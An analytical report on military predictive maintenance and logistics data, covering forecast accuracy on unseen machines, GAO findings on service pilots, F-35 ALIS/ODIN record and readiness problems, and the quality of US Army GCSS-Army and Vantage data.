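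There is little good public evidence on how these forecasts perform in war. The closest substitute is research that tests models on machines they weren't trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 hours. The average error was 128 flight hours on a compressor from another aircraft, in the same type of position and with a similar lifespan. It rose to 1,952 hours on a compressor from a different aircraft and a different type of position, which lasted about 11,300 hours. Recalibrating to that compressor's early decline and using a different type of model reduced the error to 761 hours.

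Even the 761-hour figure makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted this to hours using each compressor's actual lifespan, which a maintenance officer would not know. For one test compressor, the lifespan estimated from early readings was 21 percent too long. The two hardest cases were also compressors that lasted longer than the two used for training, whereas war is more likely to shorten a part's life.

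*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of models that combine data with physical laws, which should help them cope better with new conditions. Most of the studies that claimed to generalise had tested conditions within the range of the training data. According to the review, success in truly new conditions "remains largely unsubstantiated". The vast majority of the models gave a single figure with no measure of uncertainty, and no study linked better accuracy to better maintenance decisions.

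Published error figures can also depend on the scoring rule. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, had an AI agent rebuild published methods and test them on machines that were not in the training data. Papers on a standard set of simulated jet engines usually treat any engine with more than 125 flight cycles left as having exactly 125. Under that rule, three of the four rebuilt methods had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to the published figures. Scored on true remaining life, the four methods had errors of 31 to 37 cycles. Even on engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the rule makes no difference, the errors were 25 to 34 cycles. Errors that large would make the estimates nearly worthless to a unit choosing engines for a 30-cycle deployment, although estimates as accurate as the published figures would be useful.

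The drop was larger for bearings. Methods with published accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9 percent at identifying faults scored 58 to 67 percent when Chen and colleagues tested them on bearings the models had never seen. The researchers could not obtain the exact data splits used in the original papers, which may explain part of the gap. The simulated engines are also a limited guide to real ones. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026), another study of the same engine data, cautions that any operational claim "would require prospective field evidence".

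A more hopeful result is that AI can build new models quickly. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents two hours to write a predictor for each task in 24 public datasets. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, removed a little over 40 percent of a simple baseline's error. On the four datasets where the researchers compared its designs with rebuilt versions of published methods, only 6 of the 30 rebuilt versions beat them. Its advantage came from studying the data. When it had to plan without seeing any, its score fell from 44 to about 30. Nearly one run in ten still produced a predictor worse than the baseline.

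If this holds for military equipment, a maintenance office could build a new model from the first weeks of wartime data instead of relying on the peacetime one. The office would need accurate records from units under fire and enough recorded failures to train the model.

### Two decades of pilot projects

The Pentagon first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002, then issued a formal instruction in 2007 and updated it in 2020. When GAO reviewed progress in December 2022, it found pilot projects in every service, but no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. The department was spending nearly $90 billion a year on weapon maintenance. GAO's review left out the F-35, whose logistics software was also meant to predict faults.

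The best evidence in the review concerns avoided accidents. Sensors on an Army AH-64 Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Army's aviation and missile commander said that finding the fault may have saved two lives and the aircraft. The Navy estimated that replacing cracked or contaminated bearings and other faulty parts on its H-1 helicopters had prevented 29 emergency landings.

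Pilots of the F/A-18 and related jets had 13 episodes of problems such as lack of oxygen or loss of cabin pressure in fiscal year 2010 and 165 in 2017. The Navy introduced a predictive tool in 2019 and reported that episodes then fell by about 80 percent, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Evidence about availability is much weaker. The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance had raised the availability of its amphibious assault vehicles by 6 percent. The Air Force credited the method with eliminating 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 transports in just under two years, or about ten hours per aircraft. Army officials were confident of the benefits but told GAO they lacked the data to show cause and effect.

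Only the Navy had measures designed for predictive maintenance. For the F/A-18, it aimed to cut reactive work from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025 and to raise predictive work from 21 to 47 percent. It also aimed to cut reactive work on its DDG-51 destroyers from 55 to 38 percent. These targets are flawed because needless replacements count as predictive work. In the example of 58 alarms, 58 of the 59 jobs, or 98 percent, would be predictive, although 49 were unnecessary.

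In the Navy's first shipboard trial of the software, the crew did not act on its prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy then corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on more of the prompts in a second trial on the same ship. The crew's initial scepticism was reasonable, but a crew that has learned to ignore prompts may also ignore correct ones.

According to GAO, the services had carried out nine of its sixteen recommendations on predictive maintenance by January 2026. Every service had put a single organisation in charge of it, and all but the Marine Corps had a plan for introducing it. Eight of the recommendations concerned measuring and monitoring results, and only the Navy had completed its two. The Army said its measures might come in 2027. The Air Force had expected to finish its measures by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update.

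### The Air Force and Navy in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force's main tool is PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant), which turns sensor data and maintenance history into alerts. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* identifies it as the service's official system for predictive maintenance. The program's own web page, AFLCMC's *PANDA*, credits the software with saving thousands of maintenance hours a year, but those savings do not necessarily make more aircraft available. The service is extending the approach from 7 to 16 types of equipment, according to AviationPros' *How the United States Air Force is Integrating RFID and CBM+*.

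Most of the Air Force's newer AI maintenance projects were still experiments or market research in the summer of 2026, officials said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). The service was using predictive software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and testing tools to identify the parts most likely to ground an F-16. It planned to add AI tools for the B-52 bomber within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bomber programs, said that getting reliable results from decades of maintenance records was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". The officials gave no figures for how often the forecasts had been right.

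The Navy has made more progress on measurement. In April 2025 it issued guidance requiring annual reports on predictive maintenance, and it has built a dashboard to track the results. Its measures include hours of unscheduled work per flight hour and the average time between failures. Needless replacements are less likely to improve these measures than to raise the share of maintenance jobs that are predictive.

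In October 2026 the Navy also raised the value of an inspection contract with Gecko Robotics from $54 million to as much as $300 million, according to *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M* (Simkins, 2026). The company's drones and wall-climbing robots scan hulls, decks and welds, and AI tools look for structural damage. Shipyards can then plan repairs before a ship enters dry dock. Previously, they learned about much of the damage only after work had begun. Gecko, which is selling the service, says that in the best case its methods find problems 50 times faster and save $8 million a ship.

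The same month, Marine Corps Osprey squadrons received an AI tool intended to raise the aircraft's falling readiness rates, which lawmakers had questioned, according to *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates* (Seck, 2026).

Better forecasts will raise availability only if there are people to do the maintenance. The readiness of the Navy's amphibious ships reportedly fell to 41 percent in August 2025, against a fleet-wide goal of 80 percent by 2027. In *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026), GAO's Diana Maurer attributed falling mission capable rates to maintenance delays and shortages of parts and trained people. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, described a new AI tool, Monument, that calculates which parts would do most to restore a weapon's readiness. He said that AI was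 helping with the parts problem, but that the department lacked the workers to do the maintenance it had already planned.

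## The F-35's logistics software, ALIS and ODIN

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for 19 other countries. Its designers wanted one computer system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), to run most of the work on the ground, including fault prediction, spare parts, repair records, mission planning and training. The Pentagon is now replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

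A planner who needs to know how many F-35s can fly next week depends on the records in this software, which can understate or overstate the number. Missing data in ALIS has grounded jets that were fit to fly, while some faults that pilots clear in flight are never recorded.

### From the jet to Lockheed Martin's server

According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), each pilot carries a memory device, nicknamed the "brick", which loads the mission plan and stores maintenance data during the flight. After landing, the crew copies that data to the squadron's server, the Standard Operating Unit. Maintainers use rugged laptops to read repair instructions and record their work.

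The squadron server exchanges data with a national server, the Central Point of Entry. Each country typically has one, though the United States has a second for its training bases. The national servers connect to a single worldwide hub, the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit, which Lockheed Martin owns. According to a news report copied to the military forum DefenceTalk, squadrons' orders for spare parts go to the hub, and analysts there study reliability trends.

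ALIS grew to more than 65 applications and 8 million lines of code. In September 2019, Lockheed Martin was tracking about 4,700 open deficiencies in it. About 22 percent were in the two most serious categories, though program officials said those categories also included paperwork and requests for improvements.

### How a missing record grounds a sound aircraft

Many F-35 parts come with an electronic record of their history and remaining hours. When a maintainer installs one of these parts, its record must also go into ALIS. F-35 policy requires an aircraft to be electronically "complete" before it flies, meaning that ALIS has records for all its installed parts. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly, even when maintainers know that the part is sound and correctly installed.

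The rule has a sensible purpose, because a part with no history might be past its safe life. But it means that a small error rate can ground many aircraft. If an aircraft has 200 recorded parts and each record has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being faulty, the chance that all 200 are good is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Nearly two-thirds of such aircraft would fail the test. Even with an error rate of 0.1 percent, 18 percent would fail.

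The real error rate was sometimes far higher. The DoD Inspector General found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018 had no electronic record. GAO visited five of the ten US F-35 locations for its 2020 review, and users at all five complained of wrong or missing records. Users at one location encountered between zero and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019.

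Users at all five locations said that squadron leaders, such as officials designated by the maintenance commander, could release a jet despite problems with its ALIS records. Their willingness to do so varied by base and type of part. At the location with up to 400 problems a week, leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 bad records. One commander told GAO that he generally had his maintainers fix the data first, but that in wartime his squadron would fly and accept the risk.

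The number of jets counted as available could therefore depend on who commanded the squadron. An estimate based on the peacetime rule would understate how many jets a squadron could fly if its commander was ready to waive the rule. Users told GAO that routine waivers could also lead a squadron to miss a real fault.

Users kept separate records because they did not trust the ones in ALIS. Users at one location estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three to five full-time people. Users kept some of the information in spreadsheets and feared they would overlook something critical there. An Air Force location had 20 people working full time on ALIS problems.

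### How much flying time ALIS cost

GAO found only scattered figures for how much time jets lost to ALIS problems. One location reported that these problems had grounded its aircraft for 3,246 hours in fiscal 2018, or 0.5 percent of possible flight hours. Another reported 16,221 hours, or 2 percent, in fiscal 2019. A third figure, also for fiscal 2019, was 9,262 hours, or 9 percent. If "possible" hours means every hour of the year, the 9 percent figure covers about a dozen aircraft and the 2 percent figure roughly 90.

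In fiscal 2019, F-35s across the fleet were unable to fly any of their missions 40.5 percent of the time. ALIS would explain about a twentieth of that if it accounted for 2 percentage points, and more than a fifth if it accounted for 9. But the higher figure comes from a dozen jets, and it would be unwise to apply it to the whole fleet.

These figures probably understate the problem, because they leave out the jets that leaders released against the software's advice and the labour that went into getting others ready. Units also recorded ALIS groundings as supply or maintenance problems, so no one could tell from the fleet's statistics how many of those problems were really caused by faulty data.

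### Flying without a connection

The F-35 can fly without a live link to ALIS. Air Force general Ellen Pawlikowski compared the jet to a laptop when asked whether it could fly missions without an internet connection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The harder problem is how long a squadron can keep reliable records and get parts without the link.

The usual estimate of how long an F-35 squadron can operate with its logistics software disconnected is 30 days. According to a report on DefenceTalk, a squadron server can store data for about that long before it has to reconnect to the national server. The Pentagon also told GAO that the fleet should be able to operate for up to 30 days while maintainers tracked their work offline. Neither statement shows that flying is safe for 30 days. GAO recommended in 2018 that the program test long periods of disconnection, but by December 2019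 the Pentagon had still not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly while disconnected.

The 30-day figure also depends on the squadron having its server with it. The server travels in several cases weighing about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) each, and on a ship it typically needs its own room with suitable power and cooling. Squadrons sometimes leave it at home and send data back over the internet, which may be slow or absent at a forward base. A planner considering scattering F-35s among small airfields for six weeks would need to know which airfields' internet connections the enemy could cut.

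Squadrons at all five locations had managed to deploy with ALIS, but the preparation made it hard to leave at short notice. The squadrons also relied on contractors. One Air Force location used about eight contractor employees for each squadron server and still found this too few. According to Garbarino's *388th OSS enhancing combat capability by taking on F-35A software*, the program had planned on contractors from the start but expected the Air Force to take over eventually. A team from the 388th Fighter Wing later became the first all-military group to deploy the system, at the Red Flag exercise in Nevada.

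Disconnection from ALIS remained a concern after GAO's review. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force F-35 Wing Commander Makes Pitch for Help from Industry*, Colonel David Berkland, commander of the 354th Fighter Wing, named reliability without a connection as a challenge for operations from remote sites. In 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon check whether deployed maintainers have the authority and technical data they need. The Pentagon agreed but does not expect to finish the work until 2029.

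### From ALIS to ODIN

Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who then ran the F-35 program, told Congress that the program had for too long treated ALIS as "a piece of support equipment" instead of a complex system in its own right (AIN, 2016). By the end of fiscal 2019, the program office, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had spent about $73 million on three separate attempts to redesign ALIS. Some officials wanted to keep part of the existing code because a complete rewrite would take too long, while others wanted to discard it because it was old and full of security holes.

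The move to ODIN began in January 2020. Officials hoped that entirely new hardware and software would start to replace ALIS by the end of that year and could be fully operational by December 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. The transition was still unfinished in fiscal 2025, when the Pentagon's test office urged the program to fix security flaws before "rehosting ALIS software on ODIN". That wording suggests that ODIN will run at least some of the old code.

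The Pentagon took even longer to decide how to judge the software. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance measures for ALIS based on what users needed. Meanwhile, nobody had defined how good the software had to be, so testers checked whether each new version was better than the last. In November 2021, the Pentagon told Congress that ALIS still could not measure its effect on the fleet. The Pentagon did not give GAO documents showing a measurement process for ODIN until April 2026. The measures include how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and some relate to mission capable rates.

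GAO accepted this and closed its recommendations. The new measures may help distinguish software faults from parts shortages in future, but they came too late to explain why availability fell between 2021 and 2025.

### Resets that never reach the records

ALIS can also make the aircraft look more reliable than it is. The F-35's mission systems, which include its sensors and combat computers, sometimes become unstable, and the pilot has to reset them in flight. *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), warns that a reset in combat could have severe consequences. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them after landing, so the reliability figures omit many of them.

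In a hypothetical case where one flight in ten needs a reset and pilots report a quarter of them, the records will show one in forty, even if maintainers enter nothing incorrect. If the jets' faults are independent, a planner using those records would estimate a 10 percent chance that at least one jet in a four-jet mission will need a reset. The true chance is 34 percent.

DOT&E wants the aircraft to detect resets and create maintenance records of them without relying on the pilot, as it had recommended in each of its three previous annual reports. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its users, replied that DOT&E had paid too little attention to the office's corrective actions in the latest report. The office said it had eliminated more than 20 causes of poor readiness in the past year, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has 'Eliminated' More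 Than 20 'Readiness Degraders'*.

### Why fewer jets were ready

The mission capable rate of the US F-35 fleet fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The full mission capable rate, the share of time that jets could perform all of their missions, fell from 38 to 25 percent. Over the same period the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. Applying the mission capable rates to those totals suggests that the number of jets able to fly a mission on a given day rose by only about 50, from roughly 300 to 350. Both counts are slightly too high, because the rates cover only aircraft held by units and exclude those in depots.

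The program office studied its own performance in 2024 and identified six groups of problems:

- too few spare parts, partly because it had underestimated how many the fleet would need
- maintenance practices that kept jets on the ground longer than necessary
- too little industrial capacity to make and repair parts
- several versions of the aircraft, each with its own parts and procedures
- rigid rules for sharing costs among the countries involved
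- corrosion

The logistics software is not on the list. Air Force officials blamed part of the drop in 2025 on late software in the aircraft themselves. The program had accepted new jets that could not yet perform missions without it.

Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who took over the program in July 2025, also emphasised parts. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026), he told senators that the support system was built for 700 to 800 aircraft, while governments had accepted more than 1,300 worldwide. The hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), records him saying that the main cause was too few parts on the shelf, not a fault in the system's design.

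The program office aims for a mission capable rate of 80 percent and a full mission capable rate of 65 percent by 2030. It estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than the US services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, with over half going to parts and repair materials. Money alone may not be enough, because a Lockheed Martin study found that suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand for 48 parts. Some of the parts it identified, such as the canopy, are among the leading causes of grounded jets. Funding is also uncertain. For fiscal 2026, the program received about $2 billion less than the $9.8 billion it said it needed.

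This evidence argues strongly against blaming ALIS for most of the decline. The software was already troublesome in 2019, when users said it was better than it had been five years earlier, and in the few direct measurements it accounted for a small share of lost time. Shortages of parts, slow depots and tight budgets explain much more of the decline, and replacing ALIS would not increase the supply of canopies.

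Poor data can still make a shortage worse. GAO found that the Pentagon had no records of how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were. Without those records, a squadron may wait for a part that is sitting in a warehouse, or the program may buy one it already owns. The estimate of how many spares the F-35 would need was also too low. Program officials said that maintainers used to wait until parts ran out before ordering more, although they could have used available data to predict the best time to order. ALIS was supposed to make such predictions easier.

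Masiello told the senators that his office had since carried out a physical inventory of all the parts and that he was "quite confident" it could track them. But GAO had reported less than two weeks earlier that the inventories through fiscal 2025 covered only equipment worth more than $1 million, and that those in 2026 relied on data from contractors. GAO expects to report in more detail in late 2026.

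Even estimates of the mission capable rate differ. Masiello put it at 56 percent but did not give the period his figure covered. He did not dispute GAO's numbers, but said that context mattered. Across the 832 aircraft he counted in the US inventory, the difference between 44 and 56 percent is about 100 jets. A commander who plans with the wrong figure could be several squadrons short.

The fleet will keep growing. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more US F-35s, subject to approval and funding by Congress (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*). The framework covers sustainment as well as production (Singsit 2026, *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*), which matters because the present shortage arose from buying jets faster than parts.

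### Fees based on an adjusted rate

The program office has paid Lockheed Martin extra for meeting readiness targets, but set the targets well below what the services required. From 2020 to 2023, it paid more than $114 million of about $269 million in available fees tied to full mission capable and supply rates. GAO found that these rates generally stagnated or got worse.

This is partly because the fees were based on adjusted rates. Each quarter, officials and the company adjusted the raw rates for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a service had put off. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment lifted the full mission capable rate into a higher payment band. The company earned over $55 million for that measure, and GAO estimates that it would have earned about $30 million without the adjustments.

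GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. The adjusted rate is suitable for judging the contractor, since it may be fair not to penalise a company for someone else's delay. But a commander planning an operation needs the raw rate, because the jet is grounded whoever caused the delay.

Program officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin had considerable leverage in the negotiations and that a single target had to serve users with different requirements. They have since tied the fees to supply measures, which they say the company can control. One measure in the 2025–2028 contract is the share of aircraft that cannot perform all their missions because they lack spare parts. The company can earn fees when that share is between 24 and 38 percent, although the program's own goal is 15 percent. Even at 24 percent, about 190 jets in a fleet of 800 would be short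 of parts.

The Pentagon's inspector general criticised the 2024 contract for having no measurable readiness requirements. The department had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion by July 2025 despite the fleet's poor performance, according to *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* (Stassis, 2025). Incentive fees under the 2024 contract came to just over $3 million. The Pentagon rejected the inspector general's call to put readiness measures into its contracts, saying that the measures in the new contract were the most appropriate and that changing them would take lengthy negotiations.

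### Who controls the software and the repair data

The Pentagon bought the F-35 without getting everything it needs to maintain the aircraft. In 2020 officials told GAO that they had struggled to get the ALIS source code from Lockheed Martin and could not lead the system's redesign without it. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had told Congress that many of the system's problems arose because data passed through the company's computers, which made it unclear who owned the data.

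The same difficulty affects physical repairs. Maintainers need contractors to fix some corrosion because they lack the technical data (the drawings and instructions for the job). GAO first warned in 2014 that limited access to such data could hinder the program. In 2023, program officials said that the cost of the data and slow negotiations with suppliers had kept many planned improvements from starting. The current recovery plan includes some money for technical data, but GAO says the plan does not address the underlying access problem. A commander may therefore be unable to use a jet with a repairable fault if contractors cannot reach its base.

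Masiello told the senators the program was now getting the access it needed to support a "right to repair" and to see the whole repair system. In his written statement, he said the program is modernising its logistics systems partly to increase government control.

Allied governments have even less control. They draw on a shared pool of spare parts under nearly 100 rules for dividing costs, and any departure from the rules requires the consent of every country affected. Version 3.1 of ALIS let partner countries manage their data independently. When the Pentagon considered moving the system to the cloud, some partner representatives said their governments' security rules would probably forbid it. Two partner countries threatened to leave the program over the F-35's problems, according to Pentagon documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*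 (Insinna, 2019), but both stayed.

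## The US Army's predictive logistics and the Vantage data platform

The US Army has to keep track of many types of truck, tank and bulldozer, whereas the F-35 program has one type of aircraft and one main contractor. Soldiers still type much of the Army's data on these vehicles into the Global Combat Support System–Army (GCSS-Army), its system for supply and maintenance records. Army Vantage, a central platform built on software from the American company Palantir, combines such records so that leaders can look up the readiness of units and fleets.

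A planner working out how many trucks a brigade can send out next week depends on this chain of records. The Army also wants to forecast breakdowns and shortages of fuel and ammunition, an effort it calls predictive logistics.

### From a broken radio to a general's dashboard

Suppose a driver checks a Humvee and finds that the radio doesn't work. The driver notes the fault on an inspection worksheet, and somebody enters it in GCSS-Army. The entry ties the fault to a particular vehicle, so the workshop can order a part and record the hours spent on the repair.

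A vehicle's official status is much less detailed than what its driver knows. According to GAO's September 2025 review of ground vehicles, the Army measures availability by the full mission capable rate, while the Marine Corps uses the less demanding mission capable rate. The Army's rate excludes a Humvee with a broken radio, even though it can still carry troops. A planner who reads that rate as the share of usable vehicles might rule out a move the unit could make.

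In Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing*, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, David Markowitz, describes Vantage as the fullest and most current source on the Army's people, training, equipment and supplies. A planner can use it to check whether a unit with enough Humvees also has enough trained soldiers.

The US Army's *Readiness at the Speed of War* presents one such tool, Weapon System 360, as a way to see readiness risks across the whole service. A view that wide has to average across units, which can hide a shortage in one of them. If one company has 48 of its 50 Humvees working and another has 32 of 50, their combined readiness is 80 percent. A plan that needs 40 from each company looks feasible, but the second company is eight short until somebody moves vehicles between them. Vantage also supplies readiness data to the Maven Smart System, another Palantir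 product, which joint headquarters such as US Northern Command use.

Late entries cause a less obvious error. Suppose that in peacetime a division has 500 trucks, 10 break down and 10 return from repair each day, and every entry arrives three days late. The dashboard still shows the right number of working trucks because the two delays cancel, so checking that number would not reveal the problem. If an offensive then raises breakdowns to 30 a day while repairs stay at 10, by the third day the dashboard overstates the number of working trucks by 60, or 12 percent of the fleet.

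### Negative mileage and six-minute repairs

In *Dirty Data*, six captains at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,516 observations that soldiers had entered for 4,097 Caterpillar D7 bulldozers. Over 82 percent of the observations were useless, leaving fewer than nine useful ones per machine out of an average of 48. The records for about 62 percent of the machines had obvious anomalies, such as mileage that went down.

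The article does not define "useless", but its two percentages imply that many of the bad entries are hard to spot. If each machine had about the same number of observations, the machines with obvious anomalies would account for only 62 percent of all observations. At least half of the observations from the normal-looking machines must then be useless too, and a program that removed only the obviously faulty histories would keep them.

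The captains report similar problems across ground vehicles, which matters because one model of bulldozer may be a poor guide to the Army's trucks. For example, official records list more than 40 percent of a typical unit's dispatches (authorisations to take a vehicle out) as overdue, when the true figure is far lower. A planner relying on those records would think that many parked vehicles were still out.

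Labour records are also poor. Army rules require maintenance staff to log their work in GCSS-Army, and in a typical month over half of the entries claimed 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes). Most of the logged times were under an hour, even for jobs listed in technical manuals as taking several. Some repairs do take six minutes, but nobody can reliably tell those entries from the ones a soldier made up to satisfy the daily requirement.

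Commanders may not notice inaccurate entries, because a few very large ones offset the many tiny ones in the summaries. Suppose ten jobs take three hours each, and mechanics record eight of them as 0.1 hours and two as 14.6. The average is still three hours, although every entry is wrong. The total would help estimate a month's work, but the entries would be useless for predicting how long a particular repair will take.

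GAO was more favourable about the Army's data, judging it reliable enough to show trends in availability and cost since 2015. Both judgements can be right, because a unit that wants a replacement part has a reason to report a broken vehicle but little reason to get the mileage right, and errors that stay constant from year to year do not hide a trend. Even so, Army officials told GAO that Abrams tanks had arrived at depots in worse condition than expected, which led to months of unplanned work and extra orders for parts. The depots evidently could not tell from the availability figures how worn the tanks were.

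### What soldiers gain from accurate records

Callahan and colleagues find that mechanics have little reason to record their hours accurately, and do not attribute the bad entries to apathy or malice. Mechanics rarely use the hours they enter, and GCSS-Army has no built-in way to display them. Recording them accurately takes time that could go into repairs. The Army also assesses commanders every quarter on how much of their mechanics' time goes into maintenance, with a standard of 50 percent for soldiers and 85 percent for civilians. Some units push for 100 percent whatever the workload. The captains think enforcing the reporting rules produces more entries but not more accurate ones.

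Their counterexample is the Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform (AMAP), an experimental program that tracks aircraft mechanics' training. Units had kept these records on paper, updated them weekly at best, and often needed week-long audits to correct them. With AMAP, mechanics log each task as they finish it. The software fills in repeated details, flags likely mistakes and shows mechanics their progress. Supervisors no longer have to compile spreadsheets.

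AMAP has collected data since 2023, which its developers have used to model how mechanics' skills develop. The strongest predictors included days in service, the variety of faults a mechanic had worked on and average hours worked. Units across Army aviation have adopted the program.

This is encouraging, but the improvement in accuracy is only plausible, because the article gives no error rates from before and after AMAP. Mechanics also have a personal interest in correct training records, while nobody has a comparable interest in whether a bulldozer's mileage is recorded correctly. The Army is separately revising its maintenance rules to streamline reporting and improve accuracy, according to its article *A New Era in Army Maintenance*.

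### Sensors in place of typing

Sensors could avoid the incentive problem by collecting data without soldiers' help. The U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI* proposes combining cheap sensors with sticker-sized wireless tags and the networks that units already use to share reports.

Earlier trials showed that getting data off the vehicle can be harder than collecting it. In a brigade trial at Fort Stewart, Georgia, which the U.S. Army described in 2023, sensors collected readings and operators used tablets to record faults that sensors could not detect. The data then went over a network to a central store for analysis and display on dashboards.

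A pilot project at the National Training Center, limited to 30 vehicles of a single type, ran into unstable connections and damaged cables. Daytime uploads were so slow that the team moved them to the early morning, according to the National Center for Manufacturing Sciences' *Transportation Systems Condition-Based Maintenance Plus* (2023). The team did get the whole data chain working, but with early-morning uploads, a fault detected at nine in the morning might not reach the national database until the next day.

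In 2025 the Army was preparing a capability development document, the formal statement of what a new system must do. The first version would cover fuel, ammunition, maintenance and medical data collected on the vehicle, according to *Army Futures Command's Contested Logistics Cross-Functional Team* (Jones, 2025). The Army told GAO that it expected its first formally established predictive maintenance programs in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Army called the schedule behind that date notional and had not given GAO an update by January 2026.

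In May 2026 the Army asked companies for equipment that would send real-time data on faults, fuel, water and ammunition from vehicles to command centres. The Army Applications Laboratory (AAL) notice, *Predictive Sustainment* (2026), says that slow manual reporting forces logistics units to react to shortages instead of predicting them. Janotka's briefing for bidders, also titled *Predictive Sustainment*, states that the Army wanted only the sensors and transmitters, not forecasting software. The Army expected each supplier to deliver at least 10 units by 6 November 2026 and evaluation to continue into 2027. The table shows what the Army expects some of the vehicles to report.

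| Vehicle | Faults | Own fuel | Fuel carried | Water carried | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tactical vehicle (JLTV) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Limited |
| Medium truck (FMTV) | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Limited |
| Fuel tanker (M978) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy cargo truck (M977) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Heavy pallet carrier (M1074/1075) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
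| Water trailer (M149) | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The equipment is for armoured brigades, but the list contains no tanks or other tracked vehicles. A brigade equipped this way would know much more about the supplies on its trucks than about the fuel and ammunition left in its tanks, and someone would still have to ask the tank crews how much they had.

The Army hopes to turn such data into advice. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) gives the example of a commander who sees a message that a company will need fuel in 18 hours, with a recommended place to position the fuel. The message would come from Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that the 4th Infantry Division has been testing. It would be more useful than a spreadsheet, but the 18-hour estimate depends on the current rate of use. If heavy fighting raised that rate by half, the company would need fuel in 12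 hours.

Olsen, an Army colonel, accepts that the tools help only when units' data are timely and reliable. He also argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI, because the decisions concern resupply rather than lethal force. His argument is reasonable for ordering oil filters in peacetime but less convincing when a company may run out of fuel within range of the enemy.

### Parts that take nine months to arrive

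Better data would not have prevented most of the recent decline in the availability of the Army's vehicles. None of the 11 vehicle types GAO reviewed met the 90 percent availability goal in fiscal 2024, and five of the six combat vehicle types had not met it in any year since 2015. Parts shortages were the largest cause of lost availability for eight of the 11.

The Army had also cut depot overhauls from nearly 1,300 in fiscal 2015 to 12 in fiscal 2024. A senior official said the service had accepted the risk of not funding them. Officials said the cuts had reduced the availability of eight types of equipment.

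A forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. The program for the Bradley, an armoured infantry vehicle, had more than 40 fuel tanks on back order, and new orders took seven to nine months because several fleets relied on one supplier. A warning that a particular fuel tank will fail next month would come at least six months too late to order a replacement. Fleet-wide forecasts could help by showing how many fuel tanks the Army should order a year ahead.

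### One source for the whole Army

In September 2025 the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, ordered every command to move its business and readiness data to Vantage. Smith (2025), in *Army Directs Full Data Migration to Vantage to Boost Readiness, AI Integration*, reports that commands had 90 days to produce a plan and until 31 March 2026 to finish. They could request exceptions on grounds such as cost, effect on the mission and cybersecurity. Little public evidence shows how many met the deadline.

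The Army argues that leaders decide faster when they don't have to reconcile competing figures. But units that share a platform can still produce conflicting figures. Markowitz told Breaking Defense that duplicate analyses had helped raise use of Vantage by 40 percent in a year, with a similar rise in cost, and that users were unsure which tool was authoritative. Many soldiers did not know that official dashboards existed, so units built their own, according to *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'* (Sulzona and Daker, 2026). In February 2026, the Army held a contest to redesign the platform's home page, which it had not updated for more than two years.

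The main objection to a single source is that it removes a way of catching errors. Suppose two independent records each give the wrong status for 5 percent of vehicles. They will differ on 9.5 percent of the fleet, and a unit can inspect those vehicles. Both will be wrong about only 0.25 percent, whereas with a single record the whole 5 percent would go unnoticed.

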